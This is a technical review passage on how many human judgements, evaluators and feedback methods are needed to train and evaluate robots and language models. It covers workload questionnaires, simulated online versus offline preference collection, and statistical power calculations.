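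One feedback method may be more tiring than another that takes the same time. Researchers often measure how tiring a method is with the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire from the 1980s that people fill in after a task. It asks how mentally demanding, physically demanding and rushed the task was, how hard they had to work, how frustrated they felt and how well they think they did.

The simplest overall score, as *DexDirect* (2026) explains, is the plain average of the six answers, with the success item reversed so that a higher number always means a heavier load. Participants in the R4 study used a scale from 1 to 7:

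| Item | Average answer | Value in the overall score |
|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 2.29 | 2.29 |
| Physical demand | 1.57 | 1.57 |
| Feeling hurried | 1.71 | 1.71 |
| Effort | 2.29 | 2.29 |
| Insecurity or frustration | 1.29 | 1.29 |
| Success | 4.86 | 8 − 4.86 = 3.14 |
| Overall | | 2.05 |

A score of 2.05 suggests light work, but it can't show that ratings are easier than comparisons, because nobody in that study made comparisons. Kharyal and colleagues introduced the questionnaire after the first three of their eight participants had finished, which should leave five respondents. The averages fit seven responses, though, possibly because some people filled it in once for each task.

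White and colleagues asked similar questions after both ratings and comparisons, which makes their result more useful. People found comparisons more demanding and discouraging than ratings, but overall they liked the two methods equally. One person preferred comparisons because they were more challenging.

Scores from different studies are hard to compare. *How Should We Teach Robots?* (2026) leaves out time pressure and averages five items. Going from 1 to 2 on the scale may not mean the same increase in effort as going from 5 to 6, so *CRED* (2026) reports medians and uses a rank-based statistical test.

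An overall workload score can also hide a trade-off. In *DexDirect*, people recorded demonstrations by moving a robot arm with their own hands, which takes more physical effort than controlling it remotely. They still rated the overall workload lower, at 2.01 compared with 3.08 for one remote-control system, because moving the arm by hand was less mentally demanding and less frustrating.

*Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) compares demonstrations with preference questions, but it used a separate group of 12 people for each, and the demonstration figures came from an earlier study. People who answered questions rated physical demand at 3.8, while people who physically guided a robot rated it at 31.7. The researchers found no evidence that the questions increased mental workload, but with groups this small they could easily have missed a moderate difference.

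The effort of giving feedback depends on the number of questions as well as their type. In *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (2026), people found it less demanding to describe in their own words what they wanted from an assistive robot than to compare its possible settings. But the comparison method made them work through every pair. A method that selected a few informative pairs might have been much less tiring.

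More feedback doesn't always bring more information. Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues (2026), in *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, had 44 people sort crates in virtual reality while a robot carried them back and forth. One group had to say after every third delivery whether the robot had kept enough distance. The other group gave feedback whenever they wanted.

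People who received prompts gave 9.2 answers on average, compared with 5.2 for people who volunteered their answers, and the workload reported by the two groups did not clearly differ. But the volunteered answers were a better guide to how safe people said they had felt. The prompted answers were 93% positive, compared with 78% of the volunteered ones, possibly because each prompt appeared just after the robot had successfully finished a delivery.

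The researchers didn't train a robot on either set of answers, so we don't know which set would have produced the better policy. They also excluded four people who gave no feedback, but a developer who relies on volunteers would have to accept that some give none.

### Results that repeat and results from a few people

| Result | Evidence | People who gave feedback |
|---|---|---|
| No kind of feedback is best on every task | Metz and colleagues; Ghosal and colleagues | None in the first; 7 in the second, on one task |
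| Wrong answers can do serious harm | Lee and colleagues; the earlier Atari tests with added errors | None; both used simulated errors |
| Rating robot clips is faster than comparing them | White and colleagues | 20 |
| Ratings feel less demanding than comparisons | White and colleagues | 20 |
| R4 learns more from the same ratings than an earlier method | Kharyal and colleagues | 8, plus simulations |
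| Volunteered feedback reflects feelings of safety better than prompted feedback | Coroiu and colleagues | 44 |

Results found in more than one study come mostly from simulations, while those about speed and effort, which matter most for cost, each come from a single experiment. Limited testing with people is common in the field. Kharyal and colleagues cite a review of research from 2012 to 2024 that found that fewer than half of new methods for learning from preferences had been tested on anyone besides their own authors. Coroiu and colleagues reviewed 20 robot studies that involved people, and at least ten had fewer than 25 participants.

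## Simulated tests of offline and online collection for language models

Some of the largest savings in feedback reported for language models also come from tests with simulated evaluators. In March 2026, Asghari and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that online collection with carefully chosen questions matched offline collection with a tenth as many comparisons. They expect the advantage to grow with the amount of data, until a million online comparisons match a billion offline ones.

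### Four methods and one simulated evaluator

All four methods in the study started from the same Gemma language model, which has about nine billion parameters (adjustable numbers). The model had already been trained on example answers but not on preferences. The researchers took 202,000 prompts from an internal collection covering writing, coding, maths and other topics. They used 200,000 for training, 1,000 for tuning the methods and 1,000 for the final test.

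The simulated evaluator was a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger language model, and trained on real human feedback. It scored two answers to each prompt, used the Bradley-Terry formula to convert the scores into each answer's probability of winning, and picked the winner at random according to those probabilities. In the final test, the same reward model compared each trained policy's answers with the original model's. The policy's win rate was its average probability of winning.

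| Method | Whose answers the evaluator compares | When the policy learns | Which two answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | The original model's | Once, after all the choices | Two at random |
| Periodic | Those of the policy from the last round | After every 25,600 choices, starting afresh | Two at random |
| Online | The current policy's | After every 64 choices | Two at random out of 16 |
| Information-directed | The current policy's | After every 64 choices | The most informative pair out of 16 |

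The researchers helped the offline method by saving its policy every 160 updates and keeping the version with the best win rate on the tuning prompts.

### The affirmative nudge

Online training of this kind tends to go well for a while and then collapse. To prevent this, Asghari and colleagues changed the signal that tells the policy how much more or less likely to make each answer:

signal = P(answer beats its rival) − 0.5 + ε

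The last term, ε, is a small positive number that the researchers call an affirmative nudge. Without it, an answer with a 70% chance of winning gets a signal of +0.2 and its rival gets −0.2. If ε were 0.05, the signals would be +0.25 and −0.15, so they would reinforce the policy's answers slightly more than they discouraged them.

With the nudge, performance kept improving. Stopping early or learning more slowly also avoided the collapse, but both gave worse policies. The researchers don't give the value of ε or explain why the nudge works.

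### Measuring what the reward model doesn't know

The information-directed method also needs to know which questions are worth asking. It uses an ensemble, a set of 100 slightly different reward models that share most of their parts:

1. A main network estimates the score of an answer.
2. Each member of the ensemble adds the outputs of two small networks to that estimate. One has random settings that never change, and the other learns from the evaluator's choices.
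3. On familiar kinds of answers, the learning networks correct for the random ones, so the members agree. On unfamiliar answers, the random differences remain.

The additions increase the size of the reward model by less than 5%.

Sixteen answers to a prompt make 120 possible pairs. For each pair, every member of the ensemble predicts the probability that the first answer will win. The software sends the evaluator the pair whose predictions have the highest variance, which is their average squared distance from the mean. Here is an illustration:

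| Pair | Predictions of the 100 members | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same answer in different words | All 50% | 50% | 0 |
| A good answer and nonsense | All 95% | 95% | 0 |
| Two different interpretations of the prompt | Half 90%, half 10% | 50% | 0.16 |

The first and third pairs have the same average prediction, but only the third is worth showing to an evaluator. In one example from the paper, the task was to classify a comment about drinking water as positive or negative. The lowest-variance pair of responses was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", while the highest-variance pair was "positive" and "Neutral."

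Christiano and colleagues had also chosen questions by uncertainty in 2017, using three reward models, but this brought no reliable gain in Atari games. The method did better with language models in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study by some of the same DeepMind researchers. It allowed a reward model to perform well with far fewer questions, though the study left the policy itself unchanged.

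### What a tenfold saving would mean

The periodic and online methods both beat offline collection, and the information-directed method did best by a wide margin. With fewer than 20,000 choices, it matched what offline collection achieved with 200,000.

If people made those choices at the illustrative rates from the first section, two minutes each at $30 an hour, the labour would fall from about 6,670 hours and $200,000 to 667 hours and $20,000. Computing costs would offset some of the saving, because the policy generates 16 answers for every pair that an evaluator sees.

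### Testing the projection to a billion

To estimate what would happen with more data, the researchers fitted a curve to each method's win rate w after n choices:

w(n) = 1 − 0.5 × (n/a)^(−b)

When n equals a, the curve crosses 50%, which is the win rate of a policy no better than the original model. The exponent b sets how quickly the remaining losses shrink. If b is 0.3, ten times as many choices halve the losses.

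The paper doesn't give the values of a and b, but its two headline results show how the exponents compare. Two methods have equal win rates when

(n_online / a_online)^(−b_online) = (n_offline / a_offline)^(−b_offline)

The matching number of offline choices therefore grows as the number of online choices raised to the power b_online / b_offline. Going from 20,000 to 1 million online choices is a 50-fold increase. The matching offline number goes from 200,000 to 1 billion, a 5,000-fold increase. This gives

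b_online / b_offline = ln(5,000) / ln(50) = 8.52 / 3.91 = 2.18

So if ten times as many choices halved the offline method's losses, they would cut the online method's losses to less than a quarter. The next table keeps the measured result that 20,000 choices matched 200,000, and changes only the ratio of the exponents.

| Ratio of exponents | Offline choices matched by 1 million online | Advantage |
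|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 10 million | 10 times |
| 1.5 | 71 million | 71 times |
| 1.8 | 229 million | 229 times |
| 2.18 | 1 billion | 1,000 times |
| 2.5 | 3.5 billion | 3,500 times |

A modest error in the fitted exponents could therefore change the projected advantage several-fold. The offline data also end at 200,000 choices, and the information-directed method matched the performance at that level with fewer than 20,000. Any advantage beyond that point depends on extrapolating the offline curve. The researchers had to extend the online curve by a factor of five to reach a million choices, and the offline curve by a factor of 5,000 to reach a billion.

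The formula also assumes that both methods will eventually win every comparison, which seems unlikely for prompts that the original model already answers well. If offline collection levelled off earlier, no amount of offline data would match the better online policies, so the online advantage would be unlimited. If online collection levelled off first, its advantage would shrink as the number of choices grew.

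Even if the projection is right, the policies might differ less than "1,000 times" suggests. Suppose each tenfold increase in offline choices cuts the policy's losses to the original model by a fifth. A thousandfold increase would then roughly halve them. If each policy were trained on a million choices, the offline one might beat the original model 70% of the time and the online one 85% of the time.

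### Learning from the evaluator that sets the exam

The tenfold result was measured with a single simulated evaluator, which had one fixed set of scores and made independent random errors. Human evaluators are less regular. Asghari and colleagues chose a simulated evaluator much larger than the policy, hoping its choices would be complex enough for the results to carry over to people.

The same reward model also scored the final test. If it rated a certain layout too highly, for example, a policy that learned to use that layout would get a higher win rate whether or not people liked the layout. A method that learns faster from the reward model would also learn such biases faster.

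*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) shows that win rates can be misleading. Small language models trained on the choices of a weak reward model often had win rates above 90% according to that reward model, but their scores on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning sometimes fell by more than 10%. Stronger reward models gave lower win rates and smaller drops in test scores. Asghari and colleagues report win rates and a few sample answers but no scores on such tests.

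As of early December 2026, the method appears not to have been replicated in published work or tested with human evaluators. An exact replication would be difficult outside Google, because the prompts are internal and the paper deliberately omits some details. A newsletter article, *Efficient Exploration, Reasoning, and Training-Free MTP*, similarly concludes that the efficiency gain within the simulation looks solid but the thousandfold figure needs more caution.

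### Different meanings of "online"

Other studies also find that online methods beat offline ones, but they don't all compare the same things.

*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) compares online and offline methods that use the same stored judgements. The offline method trains the policy directly on those judgements. The online method uses them to train a preference model, which is then used to choose between new pairs of answers from the current policy. The online method requires more computing but no extra human judgements, so both methods count as offline collection in the sense used here.

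| Study | "Offline" method | "Online" method |
|---|---|---|
| Asghari and colleagues | Evaluator judges the original model's answers; policy trains on fresh answers scored by the reward model | Evaluator judges the current policy's answers |
| Tang and colleagues | Policy trains on stored answers and judgements | Policy trains on fresh answers, judged by a model trained on the same stored judgements |

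Even Asghari and colleagues' offline method trains on fresh answers, so it already has the advantage that Tang and colleagues measured. The tenfold gain must come from other differences, such as which model's answers the evaluator judges and how the software chooses them.

Tang and colleagues used an 11-billion-parameter model in place of human evaluators, and mostly trained policies with 770 million parameters. They ran tests on four datasets, which covered summaries, helpfulness, harmlessness and votes from Chatbot Arena. Online training generally gave better results than offline training for the same amount of drift from the starting model, and its best policies were better on all four datasets. The difference was largest for summaries and helpfulness.

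They then tested several explanations. One was that the online method does better simply because it sees a wider variety of answers. To check this, they saved all the pairs from an online run and used them to train a new policy offline. Training on the pairs in their original order reproduces the online run. Training on them in random order gave little improvement over ordinary offline training, except on the Chatbot Arena data. The policy seems to benefit from seeing answers like those it is currently producing.

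Policies trained offline on higher-quality answers, taken from the finished online policy, still improved only slightly on the starting model. Offline training worked better when at least one answer in each pair came from the starting model. Making the policies larger slowly narrowed the gap between offline and online training.

Training also made the winning answers in the original dataset less likely, especially in the offline runs. The policy still distinguished winners from losers because the losing answers became even less likely. The affirmative nudge counteracts the drop in the winning answers' likelihood, which may be part of why it prevents collapse.

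### Offline training that catches up

A developer may be able to get some of the benefits of online training by changing how the policy learns from stored data. In *Humanline*, Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025) made two changes to three common training methods. All three use a reference model, a copy of the policy, to measure how far the policy has moved.

- In ordinary offline training, the reference model never changes. In the new version, the program regularly replaces it with a recent version of the policy.
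- For each word or piece of a word, the program compares its probability under the policy with its probability under the reference model. The new version treats any ratio below 0.22 as 0.22 and any ratio above 4.48 as 4.48, which limits the influence of extreme cases.

The tests used Llama3-8B-Instruct, a language model with eight billion parameters. Online training gave win rates 1.3 to 1.6 times as high as those from ordinary offline training. With the two changes, offline training matched online training using the same number of examples. For one of the three methods, it also ran more than six times as fast.

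Here too, a reward model supplied the judgements instead of people. The result also depends on the data, since training on the quarter of stored answers that the starting model was least likely to produce gave clearly worse policies. This fits Tang and colleagues' finding that offline data should resemble the starting model's own answers.

In a second test, on maths problems, a smaller model generated new answers 64 times less often than in standard online training. With the changes, it still solved 59.3% of the test problems, the same as the online version. A program checked the answers, so the test needed no human preferences.

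These results weaken the case for having evaluators on call, but they don't make the information-directed method unnecessary, because Liu and colleagues didn't try to choose the most informative questions. Asghari and colleagues' system already uses a moving reference, a running average of past policies, so the first change might add little there.

### More prompts or more judgements

In *Does RLHF Scale?* (2024), Hou, Du and colleagues collected more than 200,000 prompts for training the policy, with a reward model scoring the answers. Performance on maths and coding rose quickly and then levelled off, even though the reward model's scores kept rising. Asghari and colleagues cite the paper as evidence that current methods gain little from much larger amounts of preference data, but this experiment shows something narrower, because the extra prompts required no new human judgements.

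The researchers trained reward models on up to 11,000 maths questions with up to 40 solutions each, and more data helped. For the same total number of solutions, using more questions worked better than using more solutions per question. These solutions were either right or wrong, so the result may not apply to preferences. If it does, a developer with a fixed number of judgements would do better to spread them over many prompts.

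*Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also concerns prompts for the policy. Raising the share of newly collected prompts from 10% to 20% or 50% made performance worse, possibly because good prompts were scarce.

Hou and colleagues also found that larger policies gained less. With the same reward model, the average improvement on reasoning tasks fell from 4.4% for a 9-billion-parameter policy to 1.9% for a 200-billion-parameter policy. Asghari and colleagues tested only a 9-billion-parameter policy, so their results may not hold for the much larger models that developers sell.

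### Choosing which answers to compare

According to Asghari and colleagues, the reported gains from earlier methods that select informative questions were twofold to fivefold, on a narrower range of prompts. Two later studies give conflicting results.

In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) had 30 language models answer each prompt and tested nine ways of choosing two of the answers for a large language model to judge. The table shows how many percentage points four of these methods added to the scores of an eight-billion-parameter policy and a separate reward model on standard tests.

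| Pair chosen for each prompt | Policy | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Two answers at random | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| The most uncertain pair | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| The pair with the largest plausible difference in quality | 12.0 | 33.9 |
| Answers from a large and a small model of one family, assuming the large one wins | 13.7 | 10.0 |

With the best methods, 5,000 to 10,000 pairs produced better policies than 60,000 random pairs. The last method needs no judgements, but it worked poorly for reward models and with other ways of training the policy.

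The second row seems to contradict Asghari and colleagues, who also chose the most uncertain pair. The difference may come from how the two systems use the judgements. Melikidze and colleagues trained the policy directly on the judged pairs, and it learns little from a pair of almost equally good answers. Asghari and colleagues used the judged pairs to improve a reward model. They then trained their policy on both the judged pairs and the answers that the reward model scored highest and lowest, which differ much more.

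Oh and colleagues tested a method that first picks the prompts on which the policy's answers are least predictable, then the pairs with the largest predicted difference in quality. The method did no better than random selection in most of their tests, and each round took about 20 times as long, but it prevented some of the worst failures in one small model.

All the answers in that study came from the current policy, whereas Melikidze and colleagues drew on 30 models of very different sizes. A more varied pool gives a selection method more to choose from, which may explain some of the disagreement. Oh and colleagues also tested only one such method, on models with at most seven billion parameters. For now, a developer needs to test a selection method on the particular task before assuming it will save money.

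### Waiting for evaluators

When people make the choices, an online system has to wait for the last answer in each batch before it can update the policy and prepare the next batch.

At 64 choices per batch, 20,000 choices take 313 batches. For illustration, the next table assumes that each comparison takes two minutes, that the computers need another two minutes per batch to update the policy and generate new answers, and that evaluators are paid while they wait.

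| Evaluators on call | Minutes per batch (judging + computing) | Total time | Computers waiting | Paid hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 2 + 2 | 21 hours | 50% | 1,340 |
| 16, each making four comparisons | 8 + 2 | 52 hours | 80% | 830 |
| 64, one of whom takes ten minutes | 10 + 2 | 63 hours | 83% | 4,010 |

The judging itself takes only about 670 hours. One slow evaluator per batch triples the total time because the other 63 people and all the computers have to wait.

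Offline collection of 200,000 choices would take about 6,670 paid hours, so all three arrangements would still save labour if the tenfold gain held for people. If online collection were only twice as efficient, the first arrangement would save no paid hours, because its evaluators would spend half their time waiting.

One solution is for evaluators to judge one batch while the computers train on the previous one. Their judgements then concern a slightly outdated policy, which may do little harm if the delay is short. When Tang and colleagues slightly shuffled the data from an online run, the policy learned just as well, but heavier shuffling made it clearly worse.

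Engineers face a similar problem even without human evaluators. Writing the answers typically takes more than 70% of training time, according to *Part II* (2025), a paper about a training system called ROLL Flash. Lambert notes that one very long answer can leave most of the computers idle until it is finished. Developers can keep the computers busy by training on older answers, but *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) found that this slowed early progress. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) explains that standard methods can cope with small delays, but large delays can pull the policy back towards an outdated version. Human evaluators would add further delay.

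Periodic collection is easier to schedule, but retraining from scratch in every round uses more computing. In Asghari and colleagues' version, collecting 200,000 choices takes eight rounds. Over those rounds the reward model processes about 917,000 choices, counting repeats, which is 4.6 times as many as if it trained once at the end. Shorter rounds improve the results but use more computing.

Learning from ordinary users avoids paying people to wait. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, trains one of its models on whether users accept the model's suggestions. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that releasing a new version and collecting data for the next update takes 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

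Cursor later applied the approach to Composer, a model that carries out longer coding tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes releasing a new version as often as every five hours. In a test comparing versions on real users, 2.28% more of the model's edits stayed in the code, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies.

Here, real people provide the feedback during training, but neither report compares the method with offline collection, so they can't confirm the savings found in the simulations. The feedback is a by-product of people's work and is noisy enough that Composer needs large batches of it. Users currently respond within about an hour of a suggested edit. The developers expect that wait to grow to several hours as the model takes on longer tasks, but each response should then be a better indication of whether the finished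 work was good.

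## How many evaluators and judgements a reliable conclusion needs

The simulated evaluators in the last section made up to 200,000 choices per method, so chance had little effect on the results. Studies with people collect far fewer judgements, so a small difference between two systems can easily be due to chance.

### Detecting a small difference

Suppose a developer asks people to compare a new chatbot with the old one. If the two are equally good, the new one should win half the time, but it still has an 18% chance of winning 55 or more of 100 comparisons. Researchers usually call a result significant if equally good systems would produce a result at least as extreme less than 5% of the time. Statistical power is the chance of getting a significant result when there is a real difference of a given size, and researchers usually aim for 80%.

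If the true win rate is 50% plus δ, the number of independent comparisons needed is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² / (4δ²)

where 1.96 sets the 5% threshold and 0.84 sets the power at 80%. For a win rate of 55%, δ is 0.05 and n is 7.84 / 0.01, or about 780. For 52%, n is 7.84 / 0.0016, or 4,900. Using 1.28 instead of 0.84 gives the figures for 90% power.

| True win rate | Comparisons for 80% power | Comparisons for 90% power |
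|---|---|---|
| 70% | 49 | 66 |
| 65% | 87 | 117 |
| 60% | 196 | 263 |
| 55% | 780 | 1,050 |
| 52% | 4,900 | 6,600 |
| 51% | 19,600 | 26,300 |

The 780 comparisons exclude ties, so if evaluators call a tie 30% of the time, the developer has to pay for about 1,100.

A study that is too small can mislead even when its result is statistically significant. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card et al., 2020) gives the example of a system that 65% of people prefer. A sample of 100 people has over 80% power to detect the preference, while a sample of 25 has about 30%. With 25 people, the result is significant only if at least 18 (72%) choose the same system, so every significant result in favour of the better system exaggerates its lead.

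Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, applied the formula to votes from Chatbot Arena. Among 34 pairs of models with at least 200 votes each, most were easy to tell apart. The median pair had a win rate of about 82%, which takes only 26 comparisons to detect with 90% power. But six pairs were within ten points of an even split, and a typical pair in that group needed about 500 comparisons. Near-ties were more common in a set of coding comparisons, at 41% of pairs. Lee warns that a study that finds no significant difference between such a pair may have been too small to detect one.

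Lee suggests choosing the sample size by running a pilot of 30 to 100 comparisons and putting its win rate into the formula. In one example, a 56% win rate in a pilot of 50 implies a full study of 731 comparisons. But the margin of error on 50 comparisons is about 14 points either way, so the true rate could be from 42% to 70%. It's safer to decide beforehand what size of difference would matter and plan enough comparisons to detect it.

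### Judgements from the same evaluator

The formula assumes that the comparisons are independent, as they would be if each came from a different, randomly chosen person. In practice each evaluator makes many. Someone who likes short answers will keep choosing the terser chatbot, so their fiftieth choice adds less than a stranger's first. Statisticians allow for this with the design effect, the factor by which the number of judgements has to grow:

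design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

The design effect is 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of judgements per evaluator and ρ is the correlation between two judgements by the same person. With 50 judgements each and a correlation of 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.05 = 3.45, which raises the number of comparisons needed from 780 to about 2,700.

If the average win rate is 55%, even a correlation of 0.05 means that about two thirds of evaluators have personal win rates between 44% and 66%. People could easily differ by more than that on a matter of taste.

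The next table shows how many evaluators and judgements it takes to detect a 55% win rate at this correlation. The costs use illustrative rates from the first section of $1 for a two-minute judgement and $120 for each evaluator's four hours of training.

| Judgements per evaluator | Evaluators | Total judgements | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 780 | 780 | $94,400 |
| 10 | 114 | 1,140 | $14,800 |
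| 50 | 54 | 2,700 | $9,200 |
| 200 | 43 | 8,600 | $13,800 |
| 1,000 | 40 | 40,000 | $44,800 |

Asking the same people for more judgements soon adds little. One person's judgements, however many, are never worth more than 1/ρ independent judgements, which is 20 here. A group of fewer than 40 people therefore can't match 780 independent comparisons.

Recruiting a new person for every judgement would be wasteful too, because each one needs training. The cheapest number of judgements per evaluator is

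√((cost of adding an evaluator / cost of a judgement) × (1 − ρ)/ρ)

or √(120 × 19), about 48. If adding an evaluator cost only $5, it would be about 10.

Judgements of the same prompt can also be correlated. Lee checked for this in the Arena votes and found almost no effect, since users rarely enter the same prompt twice. That check doesn't cover users who vote many times.

### Small groups in published evaluations

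Researchers have long relied on a few evaluators. In 2020, Card and colleagues reviewed 117 comparisons of language systems from papers at a 2019 conference. More than half collected three judgements per item, and three was also the most common total number of evaluators. About 69% used 100 items or fewer.

Card and colleagues then used several larger data sets to estimate how much evaluators and items vary, and simulated typical studies. With three evaluators and 100 items, a study usually had less than 80% power unless the difference was at least a fifth of the rating scale. Even with less variable data, detecting a difference of a twentieth of the scale on 100 items required ten or more judgements per item.

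Using too few evaluators can also lead to false discoveries. Steen and Markert (2021), in *How to Evaluate a Summarizer*, had 60 people judge summaries of 100 news articles. The researchers then modelled how those people differed and simulated judgements of equally good systems. When three simulated evaluators judged everything, a standard test found a significant difference in about 40% of trials, instead of the intended 5%. With 60 evaluators, the rate was still about 8%. The test treated every judgement as independent, so differences that reflected a few people's tastes could count as evidence of a general preference.

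Researchers can correct this with a mixed-effects model, which estimates and accounts for differences between evaluators, but the correction doesn't make up for having too few evaluators. In Steen and Markert's simulations, statistical power dropped sharply when few evaluators took part, even though the number of judgements stayed the same. Readers often can't check for the problem, because only 26 of the 95 evaluations Steen and Markert surveyed fully described who had judged what.

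More recent work has used larger samples. In *Revisiting the Gold Standard*, Liu, Fabbri and colleagues (2022) collected judgements of 22,000 summaries. For systems of similar quality, they found statistical power of only about 20% with 100 test articles and 50% with 500. *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (2026), which tested synthetic speech in Indian languages, found that about 200 evaluators for five systems, or about 100 for seven, gave a ranking close to the one from all the data. Getting a stable overall ranking is easier than showing that each system really beats the one below it.

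### More items or more judgements of each

A developer who can afford 600 judgements could collect one on each of 600 items or ten on each of 60. Three kinds of variation make the average score uncertain:

variance of the average = people/J + items/N + noise/(N × K)

J is the number of evaluators, N is the number of items and K is the number of judgements per item. The numerators are, in order, the variance between evaluators, the variance between items, and the remaining noise in single judgements. The formula assumes that evaluators share the work evenly. More judgements of the same items reduce only the last term, while more items reduce the last two.

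Wei and Jia (2021), in *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level*, estimated the noise in ratings of machine translations. They imagined a perfect evaluator who gives each translation the average score that people would give it. About 300 judgements from this evaluator would give as precise a result as 600 ordinary ones, so about half the variance came from noise and half from differences between translations. The table applies that split to a total of 600 judgements and ignores differences between people.

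| Items | Judgements per item | Equivalent number of items judged once |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 1 | 600 |
| 300 | 2 | 400 |
| 200 | 3 | 300 |
| 60 | 10 | 109 |

To find out which system is better on average, it is best to judge each item once. Steen and Markert reached the same conclusion for summaries, finding that studies with one judgement per summary had more statistical power than studies with the same total number of judgements but several per summary.

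Small differences between systems are hard to detect even with noiseless judgements. Wei and Jia calculate that detecting a gap of one point on a 100-point scale would take at least 10,000 judgements from a perfect evaluator. The top five Chinese-to-English translation systems in a 2019 competition were less than three points apart.

Repeated judgements are more useful for testing how well a system predicts the range of human opinion. Suppose 60% of people call a comment toxic, and model A predicts 55% while model B predicts 90%. Both match the majority, so a test of accuracy treats them as equal. Total variation, which adds up the errors in the predicted share of each answer, is 0.1 for model A and 0.6 for model B. Calculating it requires a good estimate of the 60%, which takes many people judging the same comment.

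### From 250 judgements to 50,000

Researchers at the Rochester Institute of Technology and Google simulated this choice between items and judgements per item in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (Homan, Korn and colleagues, 2024). In their simulation, model A's responses follow the same distribution as people's, and model B's are slightly distorted. They looked for the number of judgements needed to show reliably that A is better.

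The researchers concluded that the task could require 25,000 to 50,000 judgements, far more than most test sets contain. With 1,000 items, for example, detecting a difference in average error took at least 25 judgements per item. For that measure, adding judgements per item worked better than adding items. Adding items worked better when the researchers counted the items on which each model came closer to the human average.

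*Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up study, arrived at much smaller numbers. It used data in which people chose between categories, such as toxic or not toxic. For every data set, 1,000 judgements or fewer were enough on at least one measure, nearly always with more than ten judgements per item. The table gives the smallest total that was enough, with judgements per item in brackets.

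| Data | Accuracy | Total variation |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity of social media comments | 2,500 (1) | 1,000 (120) |
| Safety of chatbot conversations (DICES) | 1,000 (1) | 500 (80) |
| Offensiveness, 21 countries (D3code) | 2,500 (2) | 1,000 (140) |
| Tweets about jobs, first question | 250 (1) | 250 (40) |

Korn and Welty (2026) conclude in *Building better AI benchmarks* that the usual one to five judgements per item are often too few. This applies when the goal is to measure the range of opinion. For accuracy, one or two judgements per item worked best in all four rows.

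The totals for total variation also cover very few items, since 1,000 judgements at 120 per comment are enough for only about eight comments. In the simulation, model B was distorted to the same degree on every item, so eight comments could be enough to detect the distortion. But a real system might handle insults well and sarcasm badly, and eight comments would be a poor test of both. Pandita and colleagues had not checked their results on newly collected data because, they said, collecting it was beyond their budget.

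Much of the gap between the two studies comes from the size of the difference each tried to detect. Homan and colleagues used distortions of 0.05 and 0.1, while the results in the table use 0.3. The number of judgements needed grows with the inverse square of the difference, so a comparison that needs 1,000 judgements at 0.3 would need 9,000 at 0.1 and 36,000 at 0.05. This is only a rough guide, because one study distorted numerical ratings and the other changed the mix of categories.

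Both studies also assumed that a person's judgements of different items are unrelated. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, May 2026) dropped that assumption by resampling real judgements. In DICES, all 123 evaluators had judged all 350 conversations, so the researchers could keep each person's judgements together. In the toxicity data, the same people had judged comments in batches of 20, so they kept each batch's judgements together.

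The table shows the smallest total that distinguished the models when the researchers randomly altered 30% or 20% of model B's responses. "Answer shares" is a measure similar to total variation.

| Data and measure | 30% altered, judgements unrelated | 30% altered, shared evaluators | 20% altered, judgements unrelated | 20% altered, shared evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, accuracy | 500 | 2,500 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
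| Toxicity, answer shares | 500 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,500 |
| DICES, accuracy | 5,000 | 5,000 | 25,000 | Over 50,000 |
| DICES, answer shares | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,500 |

With 30% of responses altered, allowing for shared evaluators raised the requirement fivefold, from 500 to 2,500, on four of the eight measures for the toxicity data. But the researchers tested only certain totals, including 250, 500, 1,000 and 2,500. The true requirement could have been anywhere between 250 and 500 before the change and between 1,000 and 2,500 after it, so the increase could be anywhere from twofold to tenfold. By the design-effect formula, a within-person correlation of about 0.05 would be enough to double the requirement with batches of 20.

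These totals can't replace the 780 from the power calculation, because they come from comparing two models that imitate human labels, whereas the 780 comes from asking which of two systems people prefer. The simulations also used a different criterion, an estimated p-value below 5% rather than 80% power. A developer planning a study can reuse the method, but needs to use their own measure and evaluators, and the smallest difference they care about.

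### One judgement or several in training data

Training data have a different purpose from test data, because a reward model can average out mistakes across many items. *Clean or Annotate* (2021) gives the example of a budget of 12,000 labels. A developer can label 12,000 examples once each, or 4,000 examples three times each and keep the majority answer.

Voting makes each label more accurate but reduces the total information. The table compares the results with and without voting for a budget of three judgements, using the formula for bits in the theory section and assuming that evaluators make independent mistakes.

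| Chance that one evaluator is right | Chance that the majority of three is right | Bits from three items judged once | Bits from one majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 84% | 93% | 1.10 | 0.64 |
| 70% | 78% | 0.36 | 0.25 |
| 55% | 57% | 0.022 | 0.016 |

Judging three items once each gives more information in every row, though the advantage shrinks as evaluators become less accurate. More items also expose the reward model to a wider variety of prompts, which the count of bits does not measure. Homan and colleagues cite a 2014 paper by Lin, Mausam and Weld that also favours more items with one label each for training.

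*Training Dense Retrievers with Multiple Positive Passages* (2026) found a similar pattern in training search systems. With the number of labels fixed, labelling one relevant passage per query for more queries gave better rankings than labelling up to four per query for fewer queries. The evidence is indirect because the extra labels were for different passages and came from a language model.

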